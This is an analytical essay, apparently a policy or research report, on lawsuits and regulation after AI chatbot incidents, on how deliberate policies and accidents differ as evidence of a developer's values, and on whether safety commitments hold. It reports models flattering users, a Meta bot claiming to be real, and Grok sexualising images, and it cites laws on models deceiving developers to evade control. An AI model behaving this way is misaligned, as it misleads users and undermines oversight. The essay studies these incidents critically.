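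OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. Like xAI, it blamed misuse, but it attributed that misuse to Adam, the person who died. It argued that he had broken the terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

No verdict in the family's case had been reported by early December 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the later private suits are now in one coordinated California proceeding. Coordination spares the courts from managing the same evidence repeatedly, but it does not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. In October 2026 the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits, which they expect to join the proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that one of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old and describes the claim as negligence, which does not require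 proof that OpenAI weakened anything deliberately.

### Eight states turn to OpenAI's safety claims

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia brought similar suits. Nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel. The eight attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They say it maintained a false appearance of safety through, among other things, an unfulfilled pledge to use more of its computing power for safety research and an age rating of 12 or 13 for its app.

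The states also present the sycophancy of some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement. This treats the sycophancy as deliberate policy, although the public record on the April 2025 update points to an accident. The states may not need to prove that it was deliberate. If OpenAI told parents, without good grounds, that ChatGPT was safe, the statement could be deceptive even if the company was trying to remove the sycophancy.

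Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as evidence for claims about "rogue" agents. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### How New Mexico counted Meta's violations

According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state built its case around Meta's design choices and public statements to get around Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The case began with an undercover account. Gioino reports in *Meta’s threat to quit New Mexico* (2026) that investigators posing as a 13-year-old girl almost immediately received sexual messages from adults.

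In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. The Act covers false or misleading statements that a company makes "knowingly", but the state's courts have held that this includes statements a company would have known were misleading had it been reasonably diligent.

The 75,000 figure is a count of people, not of separate lies. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court told the jury to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. A single misleading claim that reaches many children can therefore cost far more than several bad decisions that affect a few.

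In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm. He considered the earlier jury verdict evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, but found that the state had also proved this in other ways.

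Meta argued that other platforms and other hardships also damage young people's mental health. Biedscheid replied that Meta was still a substantial cause, and that a defendant has to take its victims as it finds them. A court that followed him would be unlikely to excuse a chatbot's developer on the grounds that its rivals' models also flatter people or that a user was already unwell. The user's lawyers would still have to prove that the chatbot made things worse.

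The judge was more cautious about remedies and refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because he thought such orders would probably violate the First Amendment. PPC Land reports that he found the state's proposals on algorithms "vague and aspirational". A ban on one kind of conversation between a bot and a child is much easier to define and check, which may help explain why it survived.

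### Does either Meta case cover chatbots?

The New Mexico order bans romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. The jury had earlier penalised Meta for its statements and omissions about its platforms, and the expert testimony on chatbots that Judge Biedscheid cites came from the later trial. Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people used the bots in unintended ways, because the company had long argued that teenagers get around its safety tools.

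The judge excluded WhatsApp from the order, so the ban does not cover Meta's chatbots there. The obligations last five years, but according to PPC Land, that period pauses during Meta's planned appeal if the company posts a bond.

The states settled with Meta on 26 August 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland. Their suit concerned compulsive use of Facebook and Instagram, the data of children under 13, and misleading statements about safety. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion. Of this, $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. A separate agreement with Texas brings the figure to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted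 no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish what the company intended.

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, lists main terms that include time limits, a block on night-time use and stronger age checks, but none that mention chatbots. The closest term is a ban on further deceptive statements about Meta's safety features. An independent auditor will be able to read internal documents, but only to check whether Meta complies with the settlement, and the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

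State officials seem to think chatbots still need to be dealt with. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the Meta settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was already drafting a law to extend child safety protections to chatbots, according to Gioino.

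### Europe's Grok investigation

In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X's deployment of Grok under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their design or operation, including before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law intentionally or negligently, so it does not have to prove that X wanted the images. The gravity of the breach does affect the fine.

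X's own reports may be the strongest evidence against it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports had to cover Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, though X might argue that it is a separate service. On Vergnolle's view, failing to assess Grok would itself be a breach, whether X overlooked the danger or deliberately left it out.

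Vergnolle also concludes that Grok's guardrails "were not missing by accident". The public evidence supports this conclusion better for the images of adults than for those of children. As of 3 December, the Commission had not announced a decision.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude or sexualised pictures of real people, took effect the same week, almost a year after the flood of images on X. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones. But a specific ban lets regulators argue about what a tool does instead of whether its developer properly assessed a broad category of risk.

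### The FTC's demands

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, asked seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Those requests were for a study, but the FTC's demands in 2026 are part of an investigation into possible violations. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later in October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

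The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it does not need to show intent. An accident does not by itself violate the law, but a company that promised a safeguard could be liable if it knew the safeguard was unreliable or never checked.

### Do incident-reporting laws ask about the cause?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. It covers four kinds:

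- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a weapon that could kill more than 50 people
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk

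The incident report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or say whether anyone had approved the behaviour. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar definition and allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

These laws therefore mostly concern outcomes, but their categories also partly reflect causes. A model that escapes control or deceives its developer is almost by definition doing something the developer did not choose. A chosen policy would normally be reportable only if it led to a catastrophe. Meta's rules on flirting with children, Grok's pictures and GPT-4o's flattery would not have been reportable, however many people they affected.

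The short deadlines also make it hard to require companies to explain the cause of an incident. OpenAI needed about a week to publish a proper explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, and a company that had to name a cause within 72 hours might guess. The EU's AI Act deals with this by separating reporting from investigation. Once its rules on serious incidents apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to report an incident, then investigate it and take corrective action.

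Even then, the company would be investigating itself. Wei and Heim describe how American aviation handles this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but has no power to regulate the industry, so companies are more willing to cooperate with it. Neither the California nor the New York law creates a similar body for AI.

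## What does each kind of incident say about a developer's values?

Whether an incident came from deliberate policy or accidental failure seems to help people judge what a company cares about. Courts can usually decide a case without settling that question, but people choosing a chatbot for their children or considering a job at an AI company often want to know the answer.

When a developer chooses a rule, it trades one thing for another. When Meta's rules let a chatbot flirt with a child, the company gave up some of the child's protection, perhaps in return for engagement or a bot that refused less often. A developer that cared enough about the protection would have turned the trade down. Economists infer what people value from what they choose when they could have chosen otherwise, and they call this revealed preference. The inference holds only if the developer knew what it was choosing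 and had a tolerable alternative.

Unlike a deliberate policy, an accident is not a choice from which outsiders can infer a developer's values. A company that wanted an honest chatbot and a company that only wanted a popular one could both have ended up with GPT-4o's flattery. Carelessness before the accident may reveal something about the developer's values, but an outsider needs evidence of that carelessness beyond the accident itself.

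### The argument in invented numbers

Suppose there are only two types of developer. When growth conflicts with users' safety, a safety-first developer gives up growth and a growth-first developer gives up safety. An outsider initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either type. The probabilities in the table are invented. Each covers a single year, except in the third row, which covers three years with an accident in each.

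| What the outsider learns | Chance if safety-first | Chance if growth-first | Probability that the company is growth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy incident | 5% | 30% | 86% |
| An accident | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Three independent accidents | 6.4% | 21.6% | 77% |
| No policy incident | 95% | 70% | 42% |

The last column depends on the ratio between the two chances. A policy incident is six times as likely at a growth-first developer, so it moves the odds that the developer is growth-first from even to 6 to 1, or 86%. An accident is only one and a half times as likely, which gives 60%. Three accidents multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. The outsider would need to see five accidents to be at least as suspicious as after one policy incident.

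The accidents also have to be independent. The two flattering versions of GPT-4o in spring 2025 probably shared a cause, so they should count as little more than one accident.

The 5% is the easiest figure to dispute. Even a conscientious company could easily approve a bad sentence somewhere in a 200-page document. If the true figure were 15%, one policy incident would raise the probability only to 67%. The figure should be lower for a rule kept despite specific warnings, because a safety-first developer would rarely keep one. A policy incident therefore reveals more about a developer's values when the policy was more deliberate.

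A company can therefore benefit from persuading the outsider that a policy incident was an accident, because the outsider's estimate then rises to only 60% instead of 86%.

### Why people forgive mistakes more easily

Most people reach similar conclusions without arithmetic. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed a model of how people infer character from behaviour. In their model, people assume that an honest person won't steal in any situation, while a dishonest person may or may not steal, depending on the opportunity. They therefore treat one theft as strong evidence of dishonesty, but a day without theft as little evidence of honesty. The pattern is reversed for skill. People assume that a bad baseball player can't hit a home run but that a good one sometimes strikes out, so one home run convinces them that a player is good, even if he also strikes out.

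In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues used this model to predict when an apology works. They distinguished competence violations, breaches of trust that people attribute to a lack of skill, from integrity violations, which people attribute to a lack of acceptable principles. An apology both admits guilt and promises improvement. They expected the promise to matter more after a competence violation, because people readily believe that someone can do better next time. After an integrity violation, the admission should matter more, because it confirms a flaw that good behaviour cannot easily disprove. A denial should then work better than an apology, because it leaves room for doubt.

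In the first experiment, 200 business and management students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter said the applicant's former colleagues had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax code well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

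The second experiment, with 444 students, added a memo about an official investigation that had found her guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale, leaving out the students who learned that she was innocent.

| What the students heard | Her integrity, after apology | Her integrity, after denial | Willingness to hire, after apology | Willingness to hire, after denial |
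|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, no ruling | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Intent, no ruling | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Ignorance, ruled guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Intent, ruled guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

Before any ruling, the results fit the prediction. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the applicant was accused of acting out of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of acting intentionally. The pattern did not appear in ratings of her competence in either experiment, or in the first experiment's general measure of willingness to take a risk on her.

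In a pilot study with 71 other students, an accusation of ignorance alone cut ratings of the applicant's competence by about three points, and an accusation of intent alone cut ratings of her integrity by about as much. In the main experiment, applicants who apologised for ignorance scored 4.56 for competence, while those who apologised for intent scored 2.73 for integrity, not far above the 2.14 in the pilot, where there was no apology. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but it suggests that people are slower to forgive a bad choice than a mistake, even if they judge both about as harshly at first.

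### Does it pay to call a choice a mistake?

Kim and colleagues used the same tax return in every version of an interview. An applicant who apologised for not knowing the rules scored 5.32 for integrity, while one who apologised for breaking them on purpose scored 2.73. The researchers point out that many violations are ambiguous enough for people to see as either ignorance or intent, so much depends on how someone frames them. An accused person therefore has a reason to admit the violation but say it wasn't deliberate.

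Companies that describe a policy as an error are denying an integrity violation and apologising for a competence violation, which in these experiments was the better response to each type of violation. Meta called its passages on children "erroneous", and xAI called Grok's Nazi posts a bug. The explanation may be true, as xAI's seems to be in part, but a company would have the same reason to offer it if it were false.

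Kim and colleagues didn't test this exact move, because the recruiter, not the applicant, told the students whether the error was deliberate. *Denials and apologies* comes closer. In the first of its two experiments, 251 Americans imagined that Peter, a business partner, had withdrawn 40% of the staff he had promised to a joint project. Peter acknowledged in both versions that the staff were gone. In one he apologised and admitted moving them to a more attractive project, and in the other he said that a former employee had hired them away. Willingness to reconcile averaged 4.03 out of 7 when he blamed the former employee and 3.18 when he admitted the choice. The excuse also shifted much more of the blame away from him when people found it sincere.

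Lying about a deliberate act is risky because the lie may be exposed. In the second experiment by Kim and colleagues, students who learned that the applicant had lied in this way rated her integrity no lower than that of an applicant who had confessed, but they were much less willing to hire her. A false denial scored 0.88 points higher than a confession on willingness to hire while the truth was unknown, and 1.25 points lower once it came out. By a rough calculation, lying gives a higher expected score if the chance of exposure is below about 41%. That figure can't be applied to a real company, since it combines two experiments about an imaginary accountant. But outsiders rarely see a company's internal rules, so the chance of exposure may often be low enough for lying to benefit the company.

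Lying about a mistake was a poor choice by comparison. An applicant who denied a mistake made out of ignorance and was then found guilty scored 2.62 for integrity, as low as one who had cheated on purpose. A developer that has had a real accident therefore has good reason to admit it promptly.

### Later studies of companies disagree

Research on companies is less consistent than research on job applicants. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (2017), Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis gave 282 students at a Swedish university news articles about a fictitious energy company, Renergi, whose executives had allegedly paid bribes on the company's instructions. Half the students read about weak evidence, and the other half read about hidden-camera footage of an official taking the money. The company then either apologised or called the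 allegations groundless.

Fuoli and colleagues found that denial produced higher ratings of the company's integrity than the other response, both when the evidence was weak (3.59 against 2.44) and when it was strong (3.16 against 2.43). They had expected denial to work only when the evidence was weak. With strong evidence, students were about equally willing to trust the company after either response. The students found the footage persuasive but not conclusive, and they answered right after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged the denial a year later.

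Other work favours apology, and Grappi et al. (2024) note that crisis management research recommends it even for moral transgressions. Some of the disagreement comes from the kinds of incident studied. Fuoli and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments on companies used plane crashes, faulty products and other accidents, for which Kim and colleagues would also expect an apology to work better. The same may apply to *Administrative justice apologies and the limits of reason giving*, a survey experiment with 1,198 people about a local authority that had got a social care assessment wrong. Accepting responsibility, offering a remedy and expressing regret all raised trust, but giving reasons did not have the same effect.

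Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Corporate apologies are effective because reform signals are weighted more heavily* that people give a company's signs of reform more weight than its admission of guilt. This is harder to reconcile with the accountant experiments, and it is the opposite of what the Reeder and Brewer model implies for integrity. This may be because a company has more ways to reform than a person does. It can dismiss a manager, write a new rule or appoint an oversight committee, and Kim and colleagues had suggested that researchers should test such responses. Szanton et al. (2025), however, report that people often discount high-profile apologies, and that reminding them how common these have become makes them expect an apology more and value it less.

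Companies therefore seem to have a real but not overwhelming incentive to call a choice a mistake. It should be strongest in the first days, while the evidence is incomplete, and weaker for a company that can point to a convincing reform. None of these studies supports staying silent. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in two experiments that refusing to confirm or deny an accusation was a poor response to both kinds of violation, because it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement. Meta's lack of comment on its race rules and xAI's automatic reply to Reuters about Grok's images would both count as this kind of response.

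AI companies can also blame someone else for an incident. xAI has blamed rogue employees, hackers and "bad actors" at various times. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from a person's instructions and then explained why. Blaming outside factors restored the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least.

People can also blame the chatbot. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people who see an AI as having a mind blame it more for a moral violation and blame the company less. Musk's remark that Grok had been "too compliant", and the apologies posted by Grok's own account, encourage readers to blame Grok. The evidence is also mixed here. According to the review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and are less inclined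 to blame the organisation, although their opinion of it still falls. The review also cites customer service research in which people held the company more responsible for a robot's mistake than for a human employee's.

A company's statement that something was a mistake is therefore weak evidence that it was one.

### People's judgements can be wrong

The experiments measured people's opinions of a fictional accountant, partner or company, so nobody could check whether an accountant who misfiles a return on purpose is likely to do it again. The results would be the same even if people judge choices too harshly and mistakes too leniently.

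People may judge developers somewhat too harshly for deliberate policies. Gilbert and Malone show how much people care about intent with an example of two nephews who each break an expensive vase. The one who did it by accident gets a reprimand, and the one who did it on purpose gets "the thumbscrews". But their subject is the correspondence bias, the tendency to read character into behaviour that the situation would explain. The assumption that honest people never act dishonestly is also false, since nearly everyone has told a lie. In the invented example, that kind of assumption would replace the 5% with zero, so a single policy incident would prove that the company was growth-first.

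Pressure from competitors can also help explain an AI company's policy. If rival companion apps would push a safety-first developer to permit romantic chats with teenagers 25% of the time, and a growth-first developer 30% of the time, Meta's rule permitting them would raise the probability that Meta is growth-first from 50% to only 55%. The whole industry would be making the same bad trade, and the rule would be better evidence about the industry than about Meta. Outsiders can check this excuse by looking at what rivals did. It is a weak excuse for Grok's pictures of undressed strangers, because competing chatbots refused to make them.

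### Whose values does a company's rule express?

It's also not obvious that a company has values the way a person does. Meta's chief ethicist reportedly approved the document that allowed romantic talk with children, while its heads of child safety policy and global safety had objected to a related product. Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears* reports similar testimony about an older dispute over cosmetic surgery filters. A former executive who oversaw responsible innovation at Meta said that Zuckerberg had shut out her concerns about the harm the filters did to teenagers, but that the company's employees generally mean well about users' safety.

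A company can be full of people who care about safety and still sacrifice it if those people don't make the final decisions. A company can even adopt a rule that nobody endorses as a whole. Suppose lawyers check only whether a rule is legal, engineers check only whether they can implement it, and the policy team checks only whether it fits the other rules. All three approve, and each assumes that somebody else has asked whether the rule is a good idea. The company has then chosen a rule that expresses nobody's values, although its approval process shows that it doesn't insist on anyone asking that question.

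For an outsider, a company's values are best understood as the considerations it puts first when they conflict. By that definition, the opinions of Meta's safety staff reveal less about the company's values than the fact that managers overruled them, and it matters a great deal which managers did so. A middle manager's policy may disappear when that manager leaves. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's voting shares and Musk controls xAI, so a policy that either of them wanted is better evidence of what the company will want next year. The messages about Zuckerberg are second-hand, so this evidence is weaker for Meta.

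### The case for truth-seeking

A more basic flaw in the invented example is that it allows only two types of developer. A company might adopt a risky policy because it sincerely holds a different view of what is good for people. Suppose the outsider adds this third type, a conviction-led developer, and initially considers all three equally likely. If a conviction-led developer has the same 30% chance of a policy incident as a growth-first one, then after one such incident the probabilities are 46% for growth-first, 46% for conviction-led and 8% for safety-first. The incident makes safety-first unlikely but doesn't help the outsider distinguish between the other two.

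xAI has a serious argument of this kind. Musk has said since 2023 that he wants an AI that seeks the truth above all, and there are good reasons to worry that ordinary training won't produce one. Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings, and raters may mark down a statement that is accurate but unwelcome. GPT-4o's flattery showed how approval can pull a model away from honesty, and the approval of educated professionals could do the same on political subjects. Google's Gemini showed what can happen when a developer puts a social aim ahead of accuracy. Experts and newspapers have sometimes treated a claim as disreputable and later had to accept it. A chatbot that millions of people consult could entrench such errors for years. On this view, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims removes a distortion, and the condition that the claims be "well substantiated" is the safeguard.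 xAI also published the instruction, which a company with something to hide would hardly do.

The argument is good enough that the instruction alone does not prove bad values. But a developer committed to truth would welcome accurate answers that it disliked. Musk instead complained about a correct answer on political violence, and the new prompt changed it. He also asked for statements that were politically incorrect but true, which selects facts by their politics. A chatbot that learns only the true statements that embarrass one side will mislead people even if everything it says is accurate.

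xAI could answer much of this by scoring Grok's factual accuracy under the old and new prompts. If accuracy rose, including on questions where the truth is inconvenient for Musk, the defence would be much stronger. A shift to the right or left wouldn't settle it, since either could be a correction.

Truth-seeking also applies to only some of xAI's choices. It has no bearing on a companion that xAI told to be jealous, or on a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini.

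### The case for user choice

The defence attributed to Meta's leadership appeals to freedom. According to a February 2024 meeting summary quoted by DZRH News, Zuckerberg favoured "general principles of choice and non-censorship". A company whose products reach billions of people has unusual power over what people may talk about. If it forbids lawful conversations because some of its staff find them distasteful, it imposes their morals on users who never agreed to them. Adults read romantic and erotic novels without asking permission, and some who are lonely, disabled or bereaved may find comfort in a flirtatious chatbot that they can't find elsewhere. Safety staff mostly see the cases that go wrong, so they may underestimate how much everyone else would lose from a ban. Zuckerberg also reportedly accepted some limits for younger teenagers, which is consistent with believing in freedom for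 adults.

This position is respectable when the users are adults who know what they are talking to, and many people outside the industry hold it. It gets weaker as users become less able to choose for themselves. Thongbue Wongbandue, who was cognitively impaired, set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real, so his choice was based on a lie. Children are the clearest case, because nearly every defence of personal freedom makes an exception for them.

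Parental controls are the best test of the argument. They would have given families more choice without censoring any adult, so a company that mainly valued choice should have welcomed them. According to the employees' messages, Zuckerberg rejected them. He may have had another reason, such as the cost of building them, but a commitment to choice does not explain the decision.

Meta also never used this argument publicly for the passages on children, and instead disowned them. xAI restored its line about politically incorrect claims within days of a scandal, when leaving it out would have been easier. A company that defends a policy even when doing so hurts it probably believes in the policy, or at least has an owner who does. xAI's instruction is therefore better evidence of a conviction than Meta's rule, though a company can sincerely hold bad convictions.

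### Policies that companies drop only after exposure

Meta removed its passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Almost any company would have done so, whatever it valued, because keeping them would have been ruinous. The removal is therefore very weak evidence of what Meta values, much weaker than a company's refusal to drop a policy after exposure would be.

When a company reverses a policy after a reporter exposes it, there are two possible explanations. Senior managers may have learned something new from the reporter's questions and corrected a mistake as soon as they could. Or they may have already known, and changed the policy only when publicity threatened the company. That would not mean they wanted to harm children, but it would mean that the harm alone had not been enough to change their minds.

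The best way to tell these apart is to look at what the managers knew beforehand. After the staff's objections in 2024 and the Wall Street Journal's report in April 2025, it is hard to believe that senior people at Meta were unaware of the subject that August, even if they didn't know about the sentence about an eight-year-old.

How much a company fixes also helps show whether it is correcting an error or responding to bad publicity. A company that has discovered an error in its rules will usually look for others like it, rather than change only the passage that made headlines. By its own account, Meta at first left the other passages Reuters had asked about unchanged, including the one on race. It later suspended teenagers' access to AI characters, which went further than the first complaint required. But the New Mexico messages were about to become public, so even that step may have been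 a response to publicity Meta could foresee.

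## What does each kind say about whether safety commitments will hold?

Meta changed its rules on chatbots and children after a reporter asked about them. With more dangerous systems, outsiders would like to know beforehand whether a developer will keep its safety commitments, which are public promises to test, limit, delay or withhold a system under stated conditions. Developers make the most important commitments in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

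### Willingness and ability

A developer keeps a commitment only if it is willing to when the time comes and is able to carry it out:

P(kept) = P(willing) × P(able, given willing)

A policy incident mainly makes outsiders less confident that the developer is willing to keep its safety commitments, because the developer accepted a risk to users in return for something else. An accident mainly reduces their confidence in its ability to keep them, because its tests or controls failed to deliver what it wanted.

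Suppose Developer A has had several accidents and Developer B several policy incidents. Using invented numbers, say an outsider thinks A is 90% likely to be willing to keep a safety commitment and 60% likely to be able to, while B is 60% likely to be willing and 90% likely to be able. The outsider would then give each developer a 54% chance of keeping the commitment, but the two need different remedies. In the table, better testing halves the chance that a willing developer fails, and an enforceable duty halves the chance that a developer is unwilling.

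| | Developer A (accidents) | Developer B (policy incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| With better testing | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 |
| With an enforceable duty | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about its "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. Inability and unwillingness are about equally worrying, but they call for very different demands, because better testing helps a lot with accidental failures and does almost nothing about deliberate policy.

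In practice, a developer's ability to keep its commitments depends partly on its earlier willingness, since a company that won't pay for testers will end up unable to test. xAI's safety team was reportedly tiny for most of 2025, so an accident at xAI may also be evidence of unwillingness. Willingness also depends on how much a company would have to give up. It may be willing to publish a report but not to stop training while its rivals continue.

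A developer can also rewrite a promise before it falls due. That is more honest than ignoring it, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the original wording, so it makes sense to count the original promise as one that did not hold.

### Deadlines and safety reports

Promises to publish something on time are among the easiest to keep, and xAI broke one. In February 2025, it released a draft safety framework that applied only to models "not currently in development" and gave most of its limits as placeholders, such as "X%" (xAI, 2025). It promised an updated version within three months, but the next version was dated 20 August, three months late (xAI, 2025). In between, xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that rivals usually publish with a major model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI's first system card came out at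 about the same time as the August framework.

The August version did set numerical limits. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, concluded that the framework would reduce risk very little.

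Other parts of the August version were weaker than the February draft. In February, xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" the police and other agencies if it learned of an imminent catastrophe. In August, it wrote that it "may" do so if it decided this was warranted. It also weakened its promise to shut down a dangerous system to a "may".

xAI also listed Grok's public account on X as a kind of safeguard, because staff could watch it and respond rapidly to risks. Four months later that account was undressing strangers. The framework is about mass casualties, so the pictures did not breach it. They did show how xAI responds to a risk in plain view on the account it had described, and it let the pictures run for more than a week at enormous volume.

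In June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced this framework with one under which it will develop or release a model only if the risks are "acceptable". The section on how xAI decides what is acceptable contains neither of the old framework's two numerical limits, so the new promise is harder for an outsider to check, even though it sounds stricter.

Other companies besides xAI have also been late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In a log of changes to its framework, Anthropic (2026) lists its lapses in the first year, including a set of evaluations that it finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. These look like small failures of ability. Anthropic responded partly by loosening the rule, extending the interval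 between evaluations from three months to six.

A change in May 2025 looks less innocent. Anthropic widened an exemption in its security standard for more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor, and it may simply have been correcting a promise that nobody could have kept, but it made the change eight days before the standard first took effect.

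Meta's conduct is the hardest of the five to check against its promises, because an outsider can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold it hasn't disclosed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Meta's framework analyzes possible threats well, but leaves thresholds undisclosed and gives the board no power over releases.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

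Companies give up far more by keeping a promise to pause, and Anthropic's was the best-known promise of this kind. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but it dropped that language on 24 February 2026.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from those it only recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while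 it believes it has a significant lead. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's old promise also had conditions. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and that the second widened this to any rival about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic changed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. For future models, it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because Anthropic then stays with its default.

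Anthropic seems to have dropped a safety commitment just as it was about to become burdensome. On 10 February the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised. Two weeks later, its new policy no longer included the threshold.

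Anthropic's supporters can reasonably reply that if reaching a threshold triggers a pause, the company has a reason to decide that it hasn't reached it, and that a policy without that trigger may produce more candid assessments. The new policy also requires a risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only internally, and Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, though the post's author admits that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise.

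Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that if the promise had depended on rivals all along, Anthropic could have written that down.

Williams and Freund ended up mildly in favour of the rewrite, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, Anthropic was already unlikely to be willing to pause, and in February it merely admitted this. But a public promise can itself make a company more willing, because breaking it is embarrassing, and Anthropic gave up that pressure when it dropped the promise.

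### What the other developers weakened

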